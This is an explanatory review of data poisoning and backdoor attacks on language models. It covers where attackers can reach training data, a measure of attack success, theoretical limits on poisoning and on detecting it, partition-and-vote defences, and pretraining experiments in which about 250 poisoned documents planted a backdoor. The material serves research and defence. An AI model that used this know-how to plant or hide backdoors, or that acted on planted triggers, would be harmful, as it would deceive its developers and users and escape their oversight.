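# Manipulating training datasets to change language models: attacks, red-team tests and evidence

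## Who can manipulate a language model's training data, and where

Data poisoning means deliberately altering part of a training dataset so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It is an old problem in machine learning, but language models are unusually exposed to it because of how developers build them.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the predictions are good. The model's behaviour comes from these examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers gather the examples from web pages, code archives, hired writers, their own users and, increasingly, other language models, and there are far too many for anyone to read.

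### A harmless backdoor, and how to measure it

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to answer in German whenever a question contains the made-up word "blimrod", and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker adds examples to the training data in which questions containing "blimrod" have German answers. If the model trains on enough of them, it learns the association. It then has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue ("blimrod") is the trigger, and the behaviour or content the attacker wants (German) is the payload.

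Poisoning does not have to involve a trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes untargeted attacks, which make a model worse overall, and targeted attacks, which make it fail only on particular inputs. For example, an untargeted attack might make a chatbot switch to German at random, while a targeted one might make it do so only when somebody asks about Lisbon.

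The size of an attack can be measured by its poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or by its poison share, which is the fraction of the dataset that they make up, $|D_{\text{poison}}|/|D|$. (*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this fraction the poison rate.) In the pretraining experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 documents planted a backdoor at every dataset size tried, so the poison share that was enough for an attack fell as the dataset grew.

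The percentage of a dataset that is poisoned depends on what researchers count. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples but calculated the percentage from only the 4,500 that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Their "2%" is therefore 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set. In an older experiment on spam filters, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned 2% of the messages, but those messages were so long that they contained about six times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as all the clean mail together.

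The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model produces the payload. For $N$ test questions $x_i$ it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(M(T(x_i))\big),$$

where $T$ adds the trigger, $M$ is the model, and $F$ is 1 if the answer contains the payload and 0 if it does not. German is easy to recognise. For a payload such as "insulting" or "politically slanted" somebody has to decide what counts, and Fendley and colleagues let $F$ take values between 0 and 1 for that reason. A high rate also means little without a second measurement on the same questions minus the trigger, since a model that answered everything in German would score 100%.

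### Where a model takes in data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage and dataset behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Commercial developers don't publish most of this information, so the paper is about the best available account of how a language model is trained, although the major commercial models are larger and their training methods probably differ.

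Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large collection of text. Olmo 3's collection contained 5.9 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub. Mathematics and encyclopaedia text made up most of the rest. Anyone with a website can, in principle, supply some of this text.

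An attacker who plants 100 documents on the web cannot know how many the model will be trained on, because developers filter the data and repeat some of it. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Blocklists, spam rules and a language filter removed about 85% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remainder from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every 80 crawled. These filters target junk and repetition, so a well-written poisoned page might pass them. Sampling can then help the attacker by repeating documents. The final mix drew 409 billion tokens from a pool of GitHub code that held 137 billion, so the average file was used about three times.

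In the next, shorter stage, called midtraining, the model trains on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A document included at this stage makes up about sixty times as large a share of the data as it would in pretraining.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, training lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that response. The same process installs the backdoor, because every "blimrod" question with a German answer raises the probability of German after "blimrod". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's post-training data, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. About 302,000 of them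 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that members of the public had with a chatbot. In other datasets, the examples come from paid annotators, volunteers and other models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies crowdsourced and community contributions as the weak point because organisations find them hard to vet.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the better one. Olmo 3 used about 150,000 pairs. Some methods train the model on the pairs directly. Others first train a reward model $r$, a separate model that scores answers, by lowering

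$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An attacker at this stage may not need to write anything. Given an English and a German answer to a "blimrod" question, marking the German one as better is enough to poison the pair. The marks come from paid raters, from users or from other models.

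In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies the tasks and the scoring, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a reward model does the scoring, it reproduces any flaws in the preference data it was trained on. If a program checks the answers, as with mathematics problems or code, an attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or the checking program, because no human judges the answers.

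At any of these stages, the examples may be synthetic data, which is text generated by one model (the teacher) and used to train another (the student). The student's developer therefore has to worry about the teacher's training data as well. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as teachers, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions Anthropic models that are not on the market.

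The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish these summaries, in a form set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summaries describe the kinds of supplier but name very few. OpenAI, for instance, mentions vendors and "experienced professionals" who create training data, without naming them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, has been collecting and grading the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 of them, and another 46 models that appear to need one but have none. The group gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. Outsiders can learn what kinds of supplier a commercial model has, but usually not how closely anyone checks the suppliers' work.

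### Attackers by access

Ordinary web users have the least access to training data, but they are the largest group of potential attackers. They can publish pages, edit a wiki or upload code, but they don't control whether a crawler collects the text or whether filters keep it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that anyone can reach pretraining data, while attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack. This distinction is a little too sharp, because anyone with an account may be able to contribute some later training data. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and Anthropic may train on chats that users agree to share or send in with feedback. Users have only partial control over this data, since they write the prompts and perhaps a rating, while a model writes the answers.

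A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples can put the trigger in the question and the payload in the answer. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets. For example, 250 poisoned examples would be one in about 15 million of Olmo 3's pretraining documents, but one in 8,400 of its fine-tuning examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the outside firms that supply fine-tuning data.

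The publisher of a dataset reaches everyone who downloads it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, hosts more than 100,000 datasets, and Anthropic lists it among its sources of public data. Publishing a finished model gives an attacker even more power. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who downloads a model from an online repository, or pays someone else to train one, and checks only that it performs well on ordinary test data. An attacker who supplies that model can change the training procedure, set weights by hand and test the backdoor before release. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, where the victim does the training. An experiment in which the researchers controlled the whole training run is therefore weak evidence of what someone could do with a few web pages.

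Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples and getting back an adjusted copy. The customer controls all the data at that stage, subject only to the provider's checks. Any damage normally stays in that copy, but it reaches other people if the customer offers them a product built on it.

An insider, or an intruder with an insider's passwords, can reach every stage, including the filters and the scoring programs, and can check the results and try again. Honest staff also contribute data, since Anthropic says it may train on material from employees' use of internal models.

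People who manipulate a model's training data may not know about one another. Sanderson and colleagues study a case in which one attacker manipulates the fine-tuning data and another manipulates the preference data, and neither knows the other's examples, budget or aims. A developer who checks each stage against a single attacker has not checked for this combination.

### Prompt injection and retrieved falsehoods

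Prompt injection and the retrieval of false pages look like poisoning from the outside, but neither changes the model's weights. In prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in text that a finished model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows it. For example, a line of white text could tell a chatbot to answer in German. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web, finds a false page and repeats it. Running the same model without the page distinguishes both problems from poisoning. If the model stops answering in German, the cause was in the input, but if "blimrod" still makes it do so, the cause is in the weights.

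Confusingly, researchers also speak of "poisoning" a retrieval database, the store of documents that a model consults while it answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work in which a very small number of planted entries in such a database produced a successful backdoor without any training. Fendley and colleagues exclude attacks on models that have already finished training. The distinction matters for defence because deleting a bad page stops a retrieval problem at once but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The same page can cause both problems if a chatbot retrieves it and a crawler later collects it for the next model.

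### Planting and searching

A red team is a group of people or models that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Red teams work on training data in two ways, to answer different questions.

In one kind of test, the team itself adds a few hundred "blimrod" examples to a copy of the training data, runs the training and measures the attack success rate. Because the team knows the trigger and the payload, it can measure precisely whether the filters caught the examples and whether later stages weakened or removed the behaviour. The test shows how vulnerable that pipeline is to that kind of poison, but not whether a real attacker has already poisoned the data.

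In the other, the team gets a finished model and has to find out whether anything has been planted in it. This is a form of audit, which means examining a trained model or its data for behaviour that somebody planted or nobody intended. It is much harder because the auditor has to guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ sequences of three, and the trigger might be a writing style or a date instead of a word. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The United States government's intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on this search, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

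### From spam filters to language models

Researchers first studied poisoning in e-mail. In 2004 many people used spam filters that learned from their own mail which words suggest spam. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added about a hundred common English words to every spam message in a test collection, so that the filter came to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. Its precision, the proportion of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. They doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory, since all the big spammers would have had to cooperate. John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks at a conference that same year, but in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) he wrote that one had failed and the other was impractical. In 2008, however, Nelson and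 colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a widely used filter useless. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier with a backdoor that made it mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its performance by 25% on average. By 2020 researchers had adapted the method to language models, at first by inserting odd words or strings of characters that made a model misclassify a sentence.

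Fendley and colleagues have since surveyed the research on manipulating language models' training. They searched for papers by keyword, kept the 65 in which an attacker interferes with training, and recorded 34 traits of each. One paper can belong to several categories.

| What the papers examine | Papers (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Whether the poisoned text or model escapes detection | 39 |
| Whether the poison survives defences | 35 |
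| How little poison is enough | 28 |
| Concepts, such as a style or a political slant, as trigger or payload | 27 |
| Unusual tasks, such as writing code or making images | 26 |
| Whether the poison survives further fine-tuning | 23 |
| Whether it carries over to new tasks | 20 |
| Poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a person | 15 |

The counts show where researchers have put their effort, which doesn't exactly match where the danger lies. Many of the papers test sentiment analysis and other classification tasks, where success is easy to score, but a model that sorts film reviews is quite different from one that writes software. None of the eight headings covers text that one model generates for another. The terminology is also unsettled, so "stealthiness" can mean that poisoned examples are hard to spot or that the attacker used very few of them.

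Nearly every attack in the literature inserts or replaces text, and Fendley and colleagues stress in their review that attacks by deletion are a gap. An attacker could, for example, remove the German text so that the model never learns the language properly, and an auditor who went through the remaining data would find no bad example. Developers already delete text on a huge scale for good reasons, as they did with Olmo 3's filters, and Fendley and colleagues note how closely this ordinary curation resembles an attack.

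## Mathematical limits on poisoning and on its detection

A theorem can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has tried, whereas an experiment shows what one attack did to one model. But the theorem applies only to models and attackers simple enough to describe mathematically.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker can add at most $m$ examples to a training set and wants the ones that make the payload appear most often. In the notation already used for the attack success rate, the problem is

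$$\max_{P:\,|P|\le m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F\big(M_{\hat\theta(P)}(T(x_i))\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Here $D$ is the clean data, $P$ is the poison and $|P|$ is the poison count. The loss $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The right-hand side is the developer's problem of finding the weights $\hat\theta(P)$ that best fit all the data, including the poison, and the left-hand side is the attacker's problem. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would add a condition, for example that the model behaves normally on questions without the trigger.

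This is a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem because the attacker has to optimise over the results of somebody else's optimisation. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual approach as training a model, adjusting the poison and repeating. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that bilevel problems are NP-hard (no known method solves every case in a reasonable time) even in simple cases where the upper level is linear and the lower one quadratic.

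For a large model, exactly scoring a single candidate $P$ takes a whole training run. An attacker could instead calculate how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the final weights, but *Witches' Brew* (2020) points out that this means working backwards through every step of training. *MetaPoison* (2020) reduces the computation by looking only a few training steps ahead. It also notes that the attacker doesn't know the random starting weights or the order of the data, so poison tuned to one run may fail in the next. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) carries the calculation through a full run, but it trains a new model from scratch for every round of adjustments, which would be prohibitively expensive for a commercial language model.

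This should not reassure developers much, because poison can work without being optimal. Researchers planted backdoors with 250 documents without first solving the bilevel problem.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, showed why more clean data may not dilute the poison.

A tiny model could choose between English and German by computing a score $w_1a+w_2b$ and answering in German if the score is positive. Here $a$ is $+1$ for a question in German and $-1$ for one in English, and $b$ is 1 if the question contains "blimrod" and 0 otherwise. Answering clean questions in their own language requires $w_1$ to be positive but puts no limit on $w_2$, because clean questions never contain the word. Some poisoned examples can push training to $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$. An English question with "blimrod" then scores $-1+2=1$ and gets a German answer, while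 ordinary questions get the same answers as before. Another million clean questions would make no difference, because $b$ is 0 in all of them.

Manoj and Blum define the memorisation capacity of a type of model as the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all irrelevant to the real data, to which it can attach any combination of labels while still getting the real data right. They proved that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once. The capacity depends on the data as well as the model. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs has a capacity of at least $d-s$ if its data vary in only $s$ directions, but its capacity can be zero if the data fill the whole space. Language models have billions of weights, and real text covers a tiny fraction of possible token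 sequences, so their capacity is almost certainly above zero.

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate on triggered inputs and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a type of model is: it is the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the later finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough. The formula doesn't explain why that number is as low as 250, though. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model the result would be in the billions. The proof also assumes a two-way classifier that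 makes no mistakes on its training data, and pretraining never gets there.

The poison share matters more when the attacker wants errors on ordinary inputs, where clean examples compete with the poison. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proved that if an attacker can replace a share $\eta$ of the data, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\eta$, where VC is the VC dimension of the model type. This assumes that some model of that type makes no errors. Without that assumption, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives an unavoidable extra error proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\eta}$, and the learner has to use randomness to keep the error that low. With a VC dimension in the billions, neither result guarantees anything at any realistic poison share.

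*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models. For the paper's linear classifier, however, the size of that example (its length as a vector) has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, at least in the worst case. The paper does not study whether a filter would notice such an example, and a written document can't be made arbitrarily large in this sense.

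Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived an exact solution for a model with a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength $\alpha$ needed at poison share $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron can't learn new features, and to $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can. Cutting the poison share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. They offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant poison count, but it is only a partial explanation. Under their formula, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed poison share, so the count would still grow with the dataset.

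### Filtering and safe training

A developer could remove the poison before training, or use a training method that produces a safe model despite it. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who can do one can do the other. A good enough filter leaves data on which the developer can train a safe classifier. If the developer instead has a classifier that ignores every possible trigger, its predictions will differ from the false labels on poisoned examples, so the developer can find and remove them. Under these assumptions, then, a robust training method doesn't avoid the problem of telling poison from clean data.

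The proof assumes that the developer knows the full range of changes that might serve as triggers. For images that could be "any small change to the pixels", but for text there is no such list. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without some assumption about the data. For example, a model should learn that questions containing "Guten Morgen" often get German answers. A planted association with "blimrod" could have the same statistics, and the developer would need outside knowledge to tell which of the two was planted. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which lets them build a detector with guarantees. Experiments are needed to measure how often practical filters miss poison.

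### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit the damage from poisoned examples without identifying them. The developer splits the training data into $k$ parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example doesn't move the others. The $k$ models then vote on each answer. Since an added example reaches only one model, it can change only one vote, however the attacker designed it.

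Suppose 101 models vote on whether to answer in English or German, and English wins by 80 to 21. Every vote that the attacker flips narrows the gap by two. After 29 flips English still leads by 51 to 50, but a thirtieth would hand the win to German. For a winner with $n_1$ votes and a runner-up with $n_2$, the number of changes that the result is certain to survive is

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

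where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi count each added or deleted example as one change. An edited example counts as two, because the new version may land in a different part, so the 80–21 vote tolerates 29 additions but only 14 edits.

The guarantee also covers questions that contain a trigger. If "blimrod" is in the question and English still wins by 80 votes to 21, 29 poisoned examples cannot have changed the winner. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on models trained on clean data.

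Tolerating 250 changes requires a lead of at least 500 votes. That takes 500 models if they all agree, and about 860 if they split in the same proportions as the example. With more models, each one learns from less data. Levine and Feizi's results on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10) show how much this can reduce accuracy.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
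|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

On the harder task, adding models reduced both protection and accuracy, because weak models disagree more. A much better method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

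Pretraining a language model this way would be impractical. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining data into 500 parts would leave each model about 12 billion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion, and all 500 models would have to run for every answer. Fine-tuning is more practical because the models can share a pretrained starting point. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with a billion weights, each on 100 examples of calling software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to cause a different tool call. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One request took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove the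 delay. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor in the shared starting model would be in all 500 copies and could make them all vote for the attacker's choice.

Picking one of 150 tools is still close to classification, but in ordinary text, models that agree on the answer may split their votes between "Lisbon" and "It's Lisbon". Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token holds only if the attacker can't change the first nine. Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on each token before moving to the next, and a passage is guaranteed against only as many altered examples as its least protected token. With 20 models trained on preference data, the standard vote guaranteed about six tokens on average against one altered example, and less than one against nine.

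They did better with a weaker guarantee, that the attacker can't produce one particular harmful text. This guarantee held for 20 to 25 tokens against one altered example and for eight or nine tokens against nine, but the attacker might still express the same thing in other words. In practice, voting can help well beyond what it guarantees. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data, their most successful attack worked 49% of the time on a single model and 6% on the group of 20.

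### Undetectable backdoors

Partition and vote protects an honest developer from bad data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

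Their definition of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$ that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean", the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, so that the test does essentially no better than guessing. In the black-box version the tester can only ask the model questions. In the white-box version the tester also has all the weights.

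The black-box theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the finished model. The checker changes the decision whenever the unimportant digits of an application are a valid signature for the rest. The bank could test applications for years without finding one that triggers the backdoor. Somebody who inspected the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that sets it off.

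Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box theorem for a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The developer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest developer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input shifts the cosines by half a cycle, which reverses their signs and therefore the decision. To detect the pattern, even a tester with the weights and the training data would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

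In both constructions the attacker controls training or the finished model. The training data can be clean, in which case searching it for poison would find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can already pick out some poisoned data. Unlike with random Fourier features, gradient descent changes all the layers of a large language model, and the paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoor could survive this.

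Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the earlier lattice-based backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, because people without the key could efficiently find inputs that fooled the model at least as well. They also built a backdoor for deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely detect. It requires a random first layer that training never changes, and it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output rather than delivering a payload the attacker chose.

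*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models, but the result holds only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that is far too slow for practical use. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that defenders can remove a backdoor without detecting it if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, but answers to everyday questions have no obvious structure of this kind.

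### Backdoors planted through data alone

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who only poisons data cannot get the same cryptographic protection. A model with a working backdoor distinguishes inputs that contain the trigger from inputs that don't, so it must have learned the attacker's rule from labelled examples during training. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the victim's model to learn, and the backdoor doesn't work.

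Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, with 10,000 trigger examples the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

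The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a real auditor lacks. Kaneko also tried getting them from the backdoored model with an existing search method. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, and needed more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples. The test was still easier than a real audit, because the search used the exact payload as its target, and an auditor usually doesn't know the payload.

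*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an attacker who can choose the model's function directly and a defender who has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. A defender with limited computing power can't do this if the function class is rich enough for a function's workings to be hidden. Kaneko's result doesn't contradict that, because an attacker who only supplies data can't choose the function directly.

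### Open questions for real training runs

No theorem gives the number of web pages needed to plant a backdoor in a particular language model. The capacity result explains why a fixed number might be enough, but its estimate is millions of times too high. A useful theory would have to describe what gradient descent learns from a few hundred documents among billions, and how much of that survives later training.

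It is also unclear whether someone who only publishes web pages could plant a backdoor that no practical audit would find. Kaneko's proof assumes that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs that later set off the backdoor. A poisoned web page can look different from a chatbot conversation, so pretraining attacks may fall outside the theorem. Even where the theorem applies, finding the trigger could be too slow to be practical for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

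Partition and vote assumes that one poisoned example affects only one part of the data, but a poisoned teacher model could write synthetic examples for every part. The number of altered documents in the teacher's data could then not be used to estimate how many of the students' votes had changed. The theory of how behaviour passes from teacher to student is still narrow, and one of its main theorems applies only when both models start from the same weights.

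## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The main obstacle is the computing power that pretraining requires. Pretraining a single model with 4 billion weights for *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* took four and a half days on 16 H200 graphics processors. The models in these experiments are therefore much smaller than commercial ones, and some of the findings come from a single run. The researchers also mixed the poison directly into the training data, so the experiments don't show whether a web crawler would have collected it.

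### A fixed share of the data

Early experiments on language models poisoned the fine-tuning data because pretraining was too expensive to repeat. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, and tested what effects of the poison remained.

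Most of the poisoned documents were imitation chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks up real chats, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. They tried four payloads, each in separate models.

| Payload | Trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts produced it |
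| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The third attack did change the models' behavior. When the trigger was present, they often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, whereas a clean model would have responded normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write coherent harmful answers. If so, safety training did not necessarily remove the backdoor, and a more capable model might have complied with the requests.

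The fourth attack tried to shift the model's preference in comparisons, such as between two brands of printer or the areas of two American states. It covered 100 pairs with 50 questions each. For each pair, 40 questions went into the poison and 10 were kept for testing. The score compared the probabilities that the model gave to two prepared answers, so it shows that the model's preference moved but not how often a user would notice. The attack needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject.

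The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned tokens in tenfold steps, using only the gibberish attack. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. Since every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the attacker needed a certain share of poisoned tokens or a certain number.

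### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions reported an experiment that separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they kept the number at 100, 250 or 500 while the amount of clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. They ran each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with three poison counts and three random starting points, which produced 72 models.

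Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

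Gibberish has a very high perplexity because no token follows predictably from the ones before it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in each run, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

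A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so the share for the largest model was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20\times 13\ \text{billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The attack worked just as well when this share fell by a factor of about 22.

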